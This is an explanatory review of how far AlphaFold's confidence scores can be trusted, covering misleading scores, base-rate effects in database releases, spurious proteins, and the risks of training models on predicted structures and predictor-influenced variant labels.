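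The scores are less useful for choosing among several predictions of the same protein. AlphaFold usually produces five candidates, and most users keep the one with the highest score. Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, tested this on 100 proteins unlike those in the training data. AlphaFold 3's top choice was the most accurate candidate about 25% of the time, and AlphaFold 2's at most 35%. Picking at random would succeed 20% of the time. The wrong choice usually makes little difference, because the five candidates tend to be nearly the same. On average, it lowered the TM-score by only 0.01 to 0.02, though the largest drop was 0.17.

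High confidence also does not guarantee that the details are right. Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold 2 predictions with experimental electron density maps, which are a stricter standard than finished structures because they are closer to the original data. According to Sarti and Cazals's summary, even high-confidence regions can conflict with the maps in the arrangement of units, the path of the backbone and the positions of side chains.

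That result applies to AlphaFold 2. On Feldman and colleagues' 100 proteins, its successor, AlphaFold 3, produced significantly better structures, especially for complexes. Its confidence scores correlated more strongly with measured accuracy for single chains (0.59, up from 0.44 with AlphaFold 2), but less strongly for complexes (0.72, down from 0.83).

AlphaFold 3 also makes some new kinds of mistake. EMBL-EBI's *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with* warns that the program can turn disordered regions into helices, where AlphaFold 2 would usually draw a loose ribbon. These helices typically have very low confidence scores, but a reader who views the structure without the confidence colours could mistake them for real ones. In rare cases, AlphaFold 3 places whole identical chains on top of each other.

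### Confident but implausible structures

Errors with a high score are more serious. Sarti and Cazals describe two that recur in AlphaFold 2's predictions. One is a single helix of 100 to 300 residues, often with sharp bends and little else around it. The other is a beta-solenoid, in which the chain winds like a spring made of flat strands. Both shapes exist in nature, but AlphaFold 2 also predicts them for proteins that are unlikely to have them, often with a pLDDT above 70.

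Standard quality checks mostly miss these structures because they test for unusual bond angles or atoms that are too close together, and an implausible helix can have normal angles at every turn. Sarti and Cazals instead count how many other alpha carbons lie within 10 ångströms of each residue. Most residues in a compact protein have many neighbours because the chain folds back on itself, while a residue in a lone helix mainly has the ones next to it in the chain.

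For each protein, the analysis uses the neighbour counts at the 25th and 75th percentiles. Well-folded proteins cluster around 15 and 21. The human proteins in AlphaFold DB form another cluster around 7 and 13, which contains many partly folded and misfolded predictions. Of 73,169 experimental structures of human proteins, only 32 fall in this second cluster, and all of them are very small and partly unfolded.

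Sarti and Cazals then built a score called abstraqt for individual residues. To score a residue, they compare the neighbour counts around it with those of 100,000 residues they had labelled plausible or implausible, and average the labels of the 100 closest matches. In 3,711 of 23,393 human predictions (16%), at least a tenth of the residues had a pLDDT of 70 or more but a very low abstraqt score. In 480 predictions (2%), at least half did. Most of these residues were in long, bent helices.

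The 16% is the rate at which two scores disagree, and the true error rate could be quite different. Sarti and Cazals did not calculate abstraqt's accuracy because they knew that some of their labels were wrong. Some of the suspicious helices may also be correct for a protein that folds when it binds a partner. But there is independent evidence that many are not real, at least for the free protein. Among 273 proteins with experimentally confirmed disorder and no experimental structure, AlphaFold 2 predicted helices or strands for up to 80% of the disordered residues in some groups.

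Gao, He and colleagues (2025) report in *CONFIDE* that pLDDT often misses smaller errors, such as clashing atoms, and predicted chains stuck in a shape that a real protein would fold out of.

### Three kinds of low-confidence region

Low scores can mislead too, because some low-confidence regions are nearly right. Williams and colleagues took the regions with a pLDDT below 70 in AlphaFold DB's human predictions and sorted them by packing (how many contacts a residue makes with other parts of the protein) and by whether the backbone has the angles and bond lengths found in real proteins.

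Regions with few contacts and many impossible angles are called "barbed wire", after their wide loops. Their coordinates have no predictive value. "Pseudostructure" also has few contacts, but its geometry is more normal, so it is easier to mistake for a real piece of helix or strand. "Near-predictive" regions have good packing and normal geometry, and some are almost correct despite their low scores.

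Williams and colleagues found 551 human predictions with a near-predictive stretch of at least 30 residues, but only 35 had an experimental structure that covered much of the low-confidence part. The best matches were subunits of a complex that helps cells start making proteins. One had a very low pLDDT but still aligned well with the experimental structure. Because these are the most striking cases, they show that AlphaFold 2's confidence scores can be much too low, but not how often this happens. The method, now part of the Phenix software, can keep usable pieces of a predicted structure that a simple pLDDT cutoff would discard.

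### Altered sequences

AlphaFold is least dependable on sequences unlike any that evolution has produced. Feldman and colleagues replaced between 5% and 70% of the residues in 200 proteins, choosing changes that should do the most damage, such as a large polar residue in place of a small oily one. They compared AlphaFold 3's prediction for each altered sequence with its prediction for the original.

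With 40% of the residues replaced, the predicted structures of single-chain proteins still had the same overall fold on average, as did those of more than 40% of complexes. Most single chains also kept their predicted fold when the researchers deleted 10% of the residues. "The same fold" here means a TM-score of at least 0.5, which is a loose standard. Finer details changed sooner, and by 20% replacement, about half of the contacts between chains no longer matched the original prediction.

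The average confidence score that AlphaFold 3 uses to rank its predictions fell slowly, from 0.73 with 5% of the residues replaced to 0.62 with 20% replaced, still above the 0.6 that many researchers treat as high confidence. In 15 proteins known to switch between two folds, changes at the positions that control the switch had little effect on the predicted structure.

Nobody made the altered proteins, so there is no direct proof that they would unfold. A few of the milder changes may be harmless. But it is very unlikely that most proteins would still fold with 40% of their residues replaced by deliberately unsuitable ones.

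A likely reason for the stability is that AlphaFold uses an alignment of related natural proteins as well as the sequence itself, and in the main experiment that alignment still described the original protein. When Feldman and colleagues had AlphaFold 3 search for relatives of the altered sequence instead, the predictions changed even less. *Limitations of the refolding pipeline for de novo protein design* likewise found that AlphaFold 2 is very poor at telling damaged sequences from sound ones when it has an alignment. ESMFold, which doesn't use alignments, reacted much more strongly to the changes, although it is less accurate on ordinary proteins.

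An earlier study, *On the Robustness of AlphaFold* (2023), tested 111 COVID-19 proteins and found that changing just five residues could greatly alter AlphaFold 2's predicted structure. Its results seem to differ from those of Feldman and colleagues because it searched for the changes that would disturb the prediction most, while they report averages for changes meant to damage the protein. Confidence stayed similar in the COVID-19 proteins even when the predicted structure changed drastically, which agrees with what Feldman and colleagues found.

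Single mutations matter more in practice, because many inherited diseases come from one altered residue. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (Liu, Calabrese and O'Hern, 2026) compared AlphaFold 3's predictions with crystal structures for 6,967 pairs of a normal protein and a version with one mutation. It measured how far the mutation shifted the surrounding residues, relative to the ordinary variation among crystal structures of the normal protein. The correlation between predicted and measured shifts at the mutated residue was about 0.55 overall, but only about 0.2 for mutations with large effects. Even these figures may overstate AlphaFold 3's accuracy, because the sample excludes mutants too unstable to form a crystal.

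AlphaFold learned to predict its own accuracy by training on proteins in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), nearly all of which fold stably, so it had almost no examples of sequences that fail to fold. Its confidence scores are therefore informative on average for natural proteins with a stable shape, and least informative for inputs unlike the training data, such as heavily altered sequences.

Feldman and colleagues argue that AlphaFold 3's confidence depends more on whether a similar structure was available during training than on how good the prediction is. For single chains with no close relatives in the training data, they found a correlation of 0.51 between confidence and the similarity of the best available structure. But they also found a higher correlation, 0.59, between confidence and measured accuracy in the same kind of protein. The gap is wider for complexes, at 0.43 against 0.72.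 A good score should also be somewhat higher for familiar structures, since AlphaFold tends to be less accurate on unfamiliar proteins. A fairer test would check whether familiar proteins still get higher scores than unfamiliar ones that AlphaFold predicted equally well.

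## How are confidence scores used in practice?

Researchers often reduce AlphaFold's confidence scores to a cut-off, a colour or one average for the whole protein. These shortcuts make it practical to handle thousands of structures, but they can hide which parts of a prediction are uncertain. In large databases, even a cut-off that stops most wrong predictions can let through more wrong ones than right ones if the right ones are rare.

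### Cut-offs at 70 and 90

AlphaFold DB sorts pLDDT scores into four bands: very high (90 and above), high (70 to 90), low (50 to 70) and very low (below 50). Rennie and Oliver (2025), in *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution*, give the usual interpretation, which is that the backbone should be correct above 70 and the side chains should be too above 90, while a region below 50 probably has no fixed structure. According to Sarti and Cazals, 30% to 40% of residues in the model organisms that AlphaFold DB covers score below 70, so a cut-off at 70 removes about a third of the residues.

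Researchers use pLDDT for different purposes. *Partial Atomic Model of the Tailed Lactococcal Phage TP901-1*, which assembles a virus from predicted parts, accepted structures whose folded regions scored above 70. It calls pLDDT AlphaFold's "internal validation score". But the score comes from the same program as the structure, so it can't validate the structure as an experiment would. The researchers also used other checks, including the PAE plots.

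*Hallucinations in AlphaFold3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* (2025) uses a confidence score of 70 as the cutoff between ordered and disordered residues. But Sarti and Cazals point out that many low-scoring residues are buried inside a protein or scattered among high-scoring ones. A strict cutoff at 70 would classify all of these as disordered. It would also classify false helices as ordered when AlphaFold gives them high scores.

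A stricter cut-off doesn't help if the score measures the wrong property. When Liu and colleagues kept only structures with a pLDDT of at least 90, AlphaFold 3 was no better at predicting how a mutation changes a protein's shape. For mutations with large effects, its predictions got worse even faster than in the full set.

### One average for a whole protein

Suppose a protein has 400 residues with a pLDDT of 95 and 100 with a pLDDT of 35. Its average is 83, which falls in the "high" band but doesn't describe either part. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, the paper that introduced AlphaFold DB, recommends pLDDT for judging confidence within a single domain, so averaging it over a protein with several domains goes beyond that recommended use.

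Whether a protein's average confidence score is useful depends on the question. In *Benchmarking AlphaFold‐enabled molecular docking predictions for antibiotic discovery*, Wong, Krishnan and colleagues calculated this average for each of 12 essential proteins. Docking programs predict how a small molecule fits into a protein, so the scores of the residues around the binding site would be more informative.

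An average can also rise without any improvement in the structure. *Folding the human proteome using BioNeMo* compares the median pLDDT of predicted human proteins before and after "refinement", which includes removing low-confidence regions. It reports that refinement significantly increased the quality of the models. But removing the 100 weak residues from the example above would raise the average from 83 to 95 without changing the position of any atom. The remaining structure may be more useful for training a model, but the prediction is no more accurate.

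Average pLDDT is especially insensitive to small changes. *Using AlphaFold to predict the impact of single mutations* (Pak, Markhieva and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a drop in pLDDT could reveal that a mutation makes a protein less stable, using 1,154 mutations with measured effects in 73 proteins. The change in pLDDT at the mutated residue correlated only weakly with the measured effect (−0.17), and the change in average pLDDT had essentially no correlation with it (0.02). The team thought expectations were high enough to justify the test, despite a warning on AlphaFold DB's help page that AlphaFold "has not been validated for predicting the effect of mutations".

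### Colours and the B-factor column

AlphaFold DB colours very high confidence dark blue, high confidence light blue, low confidence yellow and very low confidence orange. Many papers use the same colours, but some reverse them. *Development of GFP-expressing infectious clones for PRRSV using TAR cloning*, a study of a pig virus, shows high-confidence regions in red and low-confidence ones in blue. Its text explains this, but a reader who knows the usual colours and looks only at the picture could mistake low-confidence regions for high-confidence ones.

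The study describes its confident regions as having "high B-factors", which points to a likely source of the confusion. Structure files have a column for the B-factor, the measure of how blurred an atom's position is in a crystal structure:

B = 8π²⟨u²⟩

where ⟨u²⟩ is the mean squared distance, along any one direction, between the atom and its average position. A B-factor of 20 corresponds to a typical displacement of about 0.5 ångströms, and one of 95 to about 1.1 ångströms. The higher the number, the less certain the position.

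AlphaFold stores pLDDT in the B-factor column of its structure files. Existing software can therefore read the score and colour a structure by it, but the column doesn't show which quantity it contains. A value of 95 marks a very blurred atom in a crystal structure, but one placed with high confidence in a prediction. A program that treated pLDDT as a B-factor and removed atoms with high values would delete the most confidently predicted parts of the structure. Crystallography packages avoid this by converting the scores first, but a researcher who writes a short script has to remember to do the same.

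### What reporting guides ask for

For predictions that are not already in a public database, Rennie and Oliver ask authors to provide the pLDDT and PAE scores, the model files, and details of the method, including the software version and any experimental structures used as templates. They ask authors to at least show the scores in a figure.

In its guide, Australian Structural Biology Computing asks authors to label every AlphaFold model as a model, include one picture coloured by pLDDT with a colour key, and share all five candidate structures, not just the best one. If a binding partner appears in the same place in all five, the interaction is more likely to be real. *High-resolution protein modeling through Cryo-EM and AI* also calls for sharing the sequence alignments and random seeds, because small differences in either can change the result.

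Nobody seems to have counted how many papers follow these guides, but some recent papers report their predictions in detail. For example, *Characterization of the Mos10 (Vps60) ESCRT-III complex*, a study of yeast proteins, gives the server, the date of the predictions, the sequence identifiers, the cut-offs and the meaning of the colours.

A paper can report confidence scores in full and still interpret them carelessly. *Deep learning-based structural prediction (AlphaFold 3) of shrimp IMNV RdRp* shows the pLDDT and PAE scores for an enzyme from a shrimp virus, along with all five models, and concludes that the scores indicate "high overall prediction accuracy". The prediction may well be accurate, but the scores are only AlphaFold's own estimates of its accuracy.

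### The 2026 release of predicted complexes

In 2026, AlphaFold DB added about 1.75 million predicted homodimers, which are complexes of two copies of the same protein. Han, Tsenkov and colleagues explain in *AlphaFold Database expands to proteome-scale quaternary structures* how they selected these from 23.4 million candidates. They used AlphaFold to predict each protein as a pair, whether or not it was known to form one, and then had to decide which predictions were believable.

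Including a protein's partner can change AlphaFold's prediction a great deal. A slime-mould protein, Q55DI5, has an average pLDDT of 51 when AlphaFold predicts it alone and 86 when it predicts two copies together, because each copy completes the other's fold. But AlphaFold can also predict a convincing pair for a protein that exists as a single copy. In *Computational prediction resolves thousands of homooligomeric phage protein structures*, pLDDT was only modestly useful for telling 196 viral homodimers (pairs of identical proteins) from 168 monomers (single proteins), while scores for the contact between the chains worked much better.

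Han and colleagues chose ipSAE, another contact score, and tested it on 1,968 homodimers and 2,211 monomers from the PDB. They used only structures released after September 2021 to limit overlap with AlphaFold's training data. With a cut-off of 0.6, 65.5% of the real dimers passed (recall), and 85.9% of the proteins that passed were real dimers (precision).

These figures imply that about 9.6% of the monomers passed. A recall of 0.655 means that about 1,289 of the 1,968 dimers passed. If those were 85.9% of everything that passed, the total was about 1,501, which leaves 212 of the 2,211 monomers.

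In the test, nearly half the proteins were real dimers. Suppose instead that only one candidate in ten is real. Of 1,000 candidates, 100 are dimers and about 66 of them pass. The other 900 are monomers, and about 86 of them pass. Only 43% of the proteins that pass are then real dimers, even though the score works exactly as well as before. In general,

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

where r is the recall, f is the share of monomers that pass, and p is the base rate, meaning the share of candidates that are real dimers.

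| Real dimers among the candidates | Real dimers among those that pass |
|---|---|
| 47% (the test) | 86% |
| 45% | 85% |
| 20% | 63% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 5% | 26% |

*Reliable identification of homodimers using AlphaFold* (Narrowe and Elofsson, 2026) cites estimates that 20% to 45% of proteins form homodimers, with the higher figure for bacteria and archaea. Assuming that only one in ten do is therefore pessimistic. These estimates come from an earlier study that also used AlphaFold, so the base rate is itself partly a prediction.

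The benchmark's error rate also doesn't apply directly to the full set of candidates. Besides the ipSAE cut-off, Han and colleagues required an average pLDDT of at least 70 and no more than ten clashes between backbone atoms. Only about 7% of the candidates passed all three filters. In the test, 9.6% of monomers passed the ipSAE cut-off. At that rate, 9.6% of the candidates would pass it even if none were real dimers. The two extra filters may explain part of the difference. The test proteins were also all stable enough for someone to determine their structure, whereas many of the 23 million candidates probably have disordered regions or few known relatives. AlphaFold may give such proteins low scores whether or not they form dimers. The precision of the released set could therefore be higher or lower than the table suggests.

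Some of the monomers that passed may be real dimers. Narrowe and Elofsson warn that the PDB's records of how many copies of a protein join together contain errors, and that it is hard to prove that a protein never pairs with itself. Each mislabelled monomer that passes makes the score look worse than it is.

The paper and website for the release also use "confidence" differently. Han and colleagues call all 1,754,242 released structures "high-confidence". The website divides the same structures into "very high-confidence" (ipSAE of 0.8 or more), "confident" (0.7 to 0.8) and "low-confidence" (0.6 to 0.7). Nearly a fifth of the structures the paper calls high-confidence, 342,738 in all, are therefore labelled low-confidence on the website. One of these is the dimer of a bacterial protein called MG101, which has an average pLDDT of 85 but an ipSAE of only 0.63. The website's label is the better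 guide to whether the contact is right, but someone who downloads the whole set and relies on the paper's description could miss it.

### When real pairs are rare

Base rates matter even more for heterodimers, which are pairs of different proteins. Narrowe and Elofsson tested AlphaFold on recent PDB structures. At a cut-off that accepted 1% of false pairs, AlphaFold found 81% of real heterodimers but only 22% of real homodimers, which are pairs of identical proteins. The ipSAE score was no better than the other scores at separating homodimers from single proteins. The false homodimers that scored well were often related to proteins that do form homodimers, which may have misled AlphaFold.

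Heterodimers are harder to find reliably in a large search, even though these results make them look like the easier problem, because fewer than one in 1,000 random pairs of proteins interact. Rennie and Oliver put the number of possible pairs of human proteins at over 200 million. If 200,000 of those pairs interact, a search with the same error rates would find about 162,000 of them along with about two million false pairs, so only 7.5% of the hits would be real.

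Narrowe and Elofsson made a similar comparison using a score from 0 to 1 that summarizes precision and recall across all possible cut-offs. With two false candidates for every real one, AlphaFold scored 0.93 for heterodimers and 0.78 for homodimers. At realistic base rates, it scored lower for heterodimers (0.52) than for homodimers (0.68).

Researchers can improve the odds of a high-confidence prediction by starting with protein pairs that have other evidence of interacting. Han and colleagues took 7.6 million pairs from STRING, which catalogues protein interactions, but did not require strong evidence for each pair. About 57,000 pairs passed the filters. Pairs were more likely to pass if they had stronger evidence in STRING, or if their two proteins had similar sequences and lengths. The effect of similarity suggests that the filters favour heterodimers that resemble homodimers. Han and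 colleagues therefore call these predictions only "tentatively" high-confidence and plan to adjust the cut-offs before adding heterodimers to the database.

### Confident structures of proteins that do not exist

Some entries in UniProt describe "spurious" proteins, which no cell makes. They arise when gene-finding programs read the wrong DNA strand or start in the wrong place. *Folding the unfoldable 2* (Orr and Bateman, 2026) cites an error rate of 1% to 2% for bacterial genomes, which would mean 2 to 5 million spurious sequences in UniProt. The estimate predates much of UniProt's recent pruning, but AlphaFold DB still uses the unpruned set.

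AlphaFold should give low confidence scores to sequences that don't belong to real proteins, and it usually does. In *Testing the reliability of AI-generated protein structures*, Xu and Salzberg (2026) created realistic but false protein sequences and predicted their structures with ColabFold, a faster way of running AlphaFold 2. About one in 435 had a confidence score above 70. At that rate, 2 to 5 million spurious proteins would produce roughly 4,600 to 11,500 confident structures of proteins that do not exist. These would be a tiny share of AlphaFold DB's 241 million structures, but they could make up a larger share of the results when a biologist searches for confident structures unlike any known protein.

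The real number is probably higher, because actual spurious proteins are often short and AlphaFold tends to give short sequences high scores. A short chain has fewer possible shapes, and AlphaFold often predicts a simple helix. Orr and Bateman tested 763 sequences from AntiFam, a collection of protein families that its curators believe to be spurious. AlphaFold 2's average pLDDT was 57 for the whole set but 71 for sequences of up to 50 residues. With AlphaFold 3, the averages were 65 and 81. The scores separated real from spurious proteins well only above about 100 residues.

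Spurious proteins can also have relatives. If a gene-finding program makes the same mistake in many genomes, the databases fill up with similar false sequences. AlphaFold then finds these when it builds its alignment of related proteins, and may treat them as evidence that the sequence is real. Orr and Bateman suggest this is why both versions of AlphaFold gave the AntiFam sequences higher pLDDT scores than random ones. ESMFold, which doesn't use alignments, scored the two groups about the same. Rennie and Oliver suggest using a scrambled sequence as a control when searching for interacting proteins, but this may be too easy a test because a scrambled sequence has no relatives in the databases.

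Orr and Bateman then trained a classifier to detect spurious proteins from their length, average pLDDT and pTM (the score for the overall fold), with separate versions for AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold. Base rates affected its performance too. When half the test proteins were spurious, the AlphaFold 2 version could find 78% of them without wrongly flagging any real protein. When only 2% were spurious, which is closer to the proportion in UniProt, it could find 46%. The ESMFold version's detection rate fell from 92% to 6%. With many more real proteins in the test, at least one was more likely to look spurious, so the cut-off had to be stricter to avoid flagging it.

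Researchers adapted the AlphaFold 2 version of a method for detecting spurious proteins to use the scores available in AlphaFold DB, then ran it on 115 million automatically annotated bacterial proteins. It flagged 378,358, or 0.3%. In a random sample of 1,000 flagged proteins, other evidence suggested that 205 were spurious and 98 were real, while about 700 remained undecided. The flagged group is therefore much richer in spurious proteins than the database as a whole, but the method is not accurate enough to justify deleting entries automatically. Because it relies on confidence scores, it probably also misses many spurious proteins that score highly.

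A high score for a protein labelled false is sometimes a sign that the label is wrong. One AntiFam family had unusually confident predictions. Orr and Bateman found that its members consistently sit next to the genes for a known bacterial toxin and its antidote, and concluded that the family is probably real. Xu and Salzberg found that some high-scoring sequences in supposedly non-coding parts of the human genome were unrecorded pseudogenes, the remains of genes that once made proteins. They argue that false positives are rare enough that almost any high-scoring structure deserves a closer look, even in non-coding DNA.

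## What happens when models are trained on predictions?

Predictions in a database can become training data for new models. For example, UniProt contains millions of protein names from Google's ProtNLM, so anyone who trains a new naming model on UniProt also trains on those names unless they filter them out. Pop and colleagues say that many databases tag predicted entries, but that it is unclear whether developers routinely use the tags when they assemble training data.

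If ProtNLM gave a protein family the wrong name, a new model trained on ProtNLM's names will learn that name as the right answer. If ProtNLM used common names too often, the new model's training data will have less variety than nature does. Test results can also look too good, as DeepECtransformer's did, because a model tested on predicted labels can score well just by matching the output of the program that produced them.

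### Training on AlphaFold's structures

*AlphaFold Database Debiasing for Robust Inverse Folding* measured how replacing experimental structures with predicted ones in training affects inverse-folding programs. These programs take the shape of a protein's backbone and propose an amino-acid sequence that should fold into it. The usual score, called recovery, is the share of positions where the proposed amino acid matches the real protein's. Picking each of the 20 amino acids with equal probability would give a recovery of 5%.

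The researchers collected 19,392 proteins that had both an experimental structure in the PDB and a prediction in AlphaFold DB with an average pLDDT above 70. The two versions of each protein differed by about 0.2 ångströms on average, a small fraction of the length of a chemical bond. The researchers trained five inverse-folding programs separately on the experimental and predicted structures, then tested them on experimental structures of other proteins. They also trained the programs on predictions they had tried to correct.

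| Program | Trained on experimental structures | Trained on predictions | Trained on corrected predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| StructGNN | 32.6% | 26.0% | 30.0% |
| GraphTrans | 32.8% | 27.1% | 30.6% |
| GVP | 34.8% | 24.4% | 31.2% |
| ProteinMPNN | 42.3% | 26.5% | 35.2% |
| PiFold | 43.7% | 17.7% | 35.4% |

Every program did worse after training on predictions, and the two best programs lost the most. The likely reason is that AlphaFold's structures are too regular, which leaves a program trained only on them poorly prepared for real ones. The length of one backbone bond had nearly four times as much variance in the experimental structures, and the backbone's angles varied more too. Some of that extra variation is probably experimental noise, so the predictions aren't necessarily less accurate.

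A developer who tested PiFold only on predicted structures would have chosen the version that does worse on experimental ones. On one set of test proteins, the PiFold trained on predictions recovered 62.9% of the amino acids from AlphaFold's structures but only 17.2% from experimental structures. The PiFold trained on experimental structures recovered about 44% from both. AlphaFold calculates a structure from the sequence, so the fine details of its geometry may contain clues about the amino acids. PiFold could have learned to use these clues, which experimental structures don't contain. ProteinMPNN, by contrast, did better when trained on experimental structures, even when tested on predictions.

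To correct the predictions, the researchers trained a small network to restore experimental structures in which they had moved one backbone atom in 10% of the residues. They then ran AlphaFold's predictions through the network. This recovered 55% to 68% of the lost performance, depending on the program.

However, the network was trained on experimental structures of the same proteins whose predictions it later corrected. The study did not test the correction on proteins without an experimental structure, which are the ones people mainly need predictions for. Training the network on the whole PDB added less than one percentage point.

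### When training on predictions works

AlphaFold 2 learned partly from predictions by an earlier version of itself, a method called self-distillation. Jumper and colleagues first trained a network on the PDB alone and used it to predict structures for about 350,000 varied sequences. They kept the high-confidence predictions, mixed them with experimental structures, and trained a new network from scratch. Although predictions made up about three quarters of the training examples, the new network was more accurate on experimental structures than one trained without the predictions.

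Part of the explanation is that Jumper and colleagues often gave the new network only a section of the protein, or fewer related sequences, so it had to reach the first network's prediction from less information. The experimental structures in the training data also provided correct answers that did not depend on the first network.

Filtering by confidence probably also helped, but it isn't enough by itself. The predictions in the inverse-folding study had passed a confidence filter too. Mixing predicted structures with experimental ones might have reduced the damage, but that study did not test this. The same paper lists ESM-IF, an inverse-folding program trained on millions of predicted structures as well as experimental ones, among the strong performers.

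The effect also depends on whether the predicted structure is the model's target or its input. AlphaFold 2 learned to produce predicted structures from real sequences, so an overly regular structure made the training target slightly wrong. An inverse-folding program takes the predicted structure as input and can come to rely on details that real structures lack.

Training on predictions can pass on an older model's strengths as well as its errors. Google DeepMind greatly reduced the number of false helices AlphaFold 3 produced by also training it on structures predicted by an earlier version of AlphaFold, which was less prone to this fault.

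### Model collapse

Training each new model on the previous one's output can cause model collapse, a gradual loss of variety and accuracy over many generations.

Suppose a dataset contains 100 enzymes, one of which has a rare function. A model learns how common each function is and generates 100 new examples, which are the next model's only training data. The chance that the new examples omit the rare function is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and if they do, no later model in the chain can learn it.

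One way to measure variety is the chance that two examples drawn at random have different functions. If V₀ is the variety at the start and n is the number of examples in each generation, the average variety after t generations is

V_t = V₀ × (1 − 1/n)^t

With 100 examples per generation, about 61% of the original variety remains after 50 generations and 13% after 200. Each model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly, so the loss comes only from random sampling.

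*Context Collapse* (2026) summarises the best-known demonstration, which Shumailov and colleagues published in 2024. They trained successive language models on the output of earlier ones. At first, the models began to lose rare patterns while their average performance still looked stable. Later models produced less varied and less accurate text, and in extreme cases nonsense. When the researchers kept a random tenth of the original text in each round of training, the decline was minor.

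Scientific databases usually add new entries to old ones instead of replacing them, which makes a large difference. Suppose each new set of 100 examples joins the existing data, and each model learns from everything so far. When the database reaches k sets, the average variety shrinks by a factor of

1 − 1/(n × k²)

This factor quickly approaches 1, so the total loss stays below 0.7% no matter how many generations follow. The rare enzyme also stays in the data, even though real examples make up only 1% of the total after 100 sets.

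This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the models have no bias of their own. A model that overuses common labels, as DeepECtransformer seems to, would push the data further towards those labels with each round of training. Mathematical work on less simplified models also has mixed results. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues proved in 2024 that repeated training stays stable if the first model is good enough and the share of real data is large enough. Barzilai and Shamir showed in 2025 that models can avoid collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, but only under certain statistical assumptions. Without those assumptions, collapse can happen quickly even if the original data remain.

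The experimental evidence for model collapse comes from text and images. In March 2025, Pop and colleagues wrote that its extent in computational biology's classification tasks was unexplored, and no one seems to have demonstrated it in a scientific database yet. The inverse-folding study comes closest, since it found less variety in the training data and worse performance after a single generation. It did not test further generations, so it can't show whether these effects would grow.

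### How predictions shape the labels on genetic variants

In medical genetics, predictions can influence the labels that researchers later use to train and test new predictors. Many of these labels concern missense variants, which are DNA changes that replace one amino acid in a protein. A laboratory that finds one in a patient classifies it as pathogenic (disease-causing), benign or of uncertain significance. To do this, the laboratory combines evidence such as how common the variant is in the population, how the altered protein behaves in experiments, and the score from a variant effect predictor, a program that estimates how harmful the change is.

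Under the US guidelines, each piece of evidence about a variant can count as points. *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* explains that a predictor's score can add or subtract one, two or four points, depending on its strength. A variant needs six points to be "likely pathogenic", so one point from a predictor is enough if the other evidence gives it five. Laboratories share many of their classifications through ClinVar, a public archive that developers use to train and test later predictors.

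Suppose a predictor is right about 80% of variants. If 30% of the test labels simply follow its score and the rest are independent and correct, its measured accuracy will be

0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.86

The extra six percentage points come from scoring the predictor against labels it produced. A newer predictor trained on those labels could gain in a similar way.

The size of this effect is unknown. Karchin, Radivojac and colleagues (2024), in *Improving transparency of computational tools for variant effect prediction*, warn that it may be hard to measure, because ClinVar may not list all the criteria behind a classification. Researchers whose papers feed another database of disease mutations may also have used predictors without mentioning them. The influence of predictions could be growing. According to *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant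 data*, they used to count mainly as the weakest level of evidence, but recent recommendations allow some to count for more.

Karchin and colleagues also warn about double counting. Many predictors use a variant's frequency in the population as an input. If a laboratory counts the frequency as one piece of evidence and the predictor's score as another, it counts part of the same information twice.

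### How much the tests flatter predictors

Overlap between training and test data is easier to study than the influence of predictors on labels. *The evaluation of tools used to predict the impact of missense variants* (Grimm, Azencott and colleagues, 2015) compared ten tools on five datasets and found that overlap could make the wrong tool look best. Sometimes the same variant appears in both the training and test data, so the predictor has been trained on the answer. In other cases the variants differ but come from the same protein. If 95 of a gene's 100 known variants are pathogenic, a predictor can get 95% of them right by labelling every variant in that gene pathogenic, but it would not help a doctor identify the five harmless ones.

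In *Variant effect predictor correlation with functional assays is reflective of clinical classification*, Livesey and Marsh (2025) checked how much such problems affect the rankings. They first ranked 97 predictors against laboratory measurements from 36 human proteins. To get these measurements, researchers make thousands of altered versions of a protein and test how well each one works, so the labels don't come from doctors or databases. They then ranked 83 of the predictors on clinical data from 819 proteins, without removing variants that the predictors had trained on.

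SNPred and MetaRNN, both trained on clinical labels, ranked first and second on the clinical data but 13th and 18th on the laboratory measurements. The correlation between the results of the two tests was 0.98 for predictors that used no human variant data and 0.84 for those trained on clinical labels. Predictors trained on clinical labels tended to do better on the clinical test than expected from their laboratory results.

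Livesey and Marsh attribute this mainly to overlap with the training data. Some of the advantage could be real, since clinical labels may contain information about disease that a laboratory test misses. But the two VARITY predictors were also trained on clinical labels and showed no sign of inflated results, so a predictor can learn from such labels without gaining an unfair advantage.

The laboratory benchmark isn't perfectly neutral either. When a protein had several sets of measurements, Livesey and Marsh chose the one that agreed best with the predictors overall. They did this to avoid outliers, but it could make predictors in general look more accurate than they are. The choice should have less effect on how the predictors rank against each other.

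Overlap between training and test data is hard to trace because many predictors use other predictors' scores as inputs. *From conservation scores to language models* (Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 174 tools and found that about 30% used at least one score from a predictor trained on disease labels. MetaRNN combines 16 scores, some from tools that also combine other predictors' scores. Even if MetaRNN's developers remove every test variant from their own training data, one of the component tools may have been trained on some of those variants.

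Experts disagree about whether CADD, a widely used predictor, is affected. Bulloni and colleagues treat it as safe because it learned from evolutionary data, not disease labels. Livesey and Marsh put it in the at-risk group because one of its inputs is the score from PolyPhen-2, which was trained on disease labels. Both descriptions are accurate, but Livesey and Marsh's stricter classification seems more sensible for a test that is supposed to be independent.

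Predictors can also inherit biases from ClinVar, which overrepresents variants from people of European ancestry. Bulloni and colleagues cite a comparison of 14 ancestry groups in which predictors trained on clinical labels classified variants as pathogenic too often in non-European populations. Predictors that used no human variant data did not have this problem. If laboratories used the biased scores as evidence, some of the errors could return to ClinVar as new labels.

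### Breaking the loop

The usual safeguard is to keep training data out of the test. *Guidelines for releasing a variant effect predictor* recommends excluding every variant used in training, along with any other variant at the same position in the protein. Bulloni and colleagues go further and recommend grouping similar proteins, then putting each group entirely in either the training data or the test. Another option is to test predictors on each gene separately, as Livesey and Marsh did, so that information about which genes have mostly harmful variants can't raise a predictor's score. They also recommend using rare variants from the general population as the harmless examples, since many predictors already treat common variants as likely benign.

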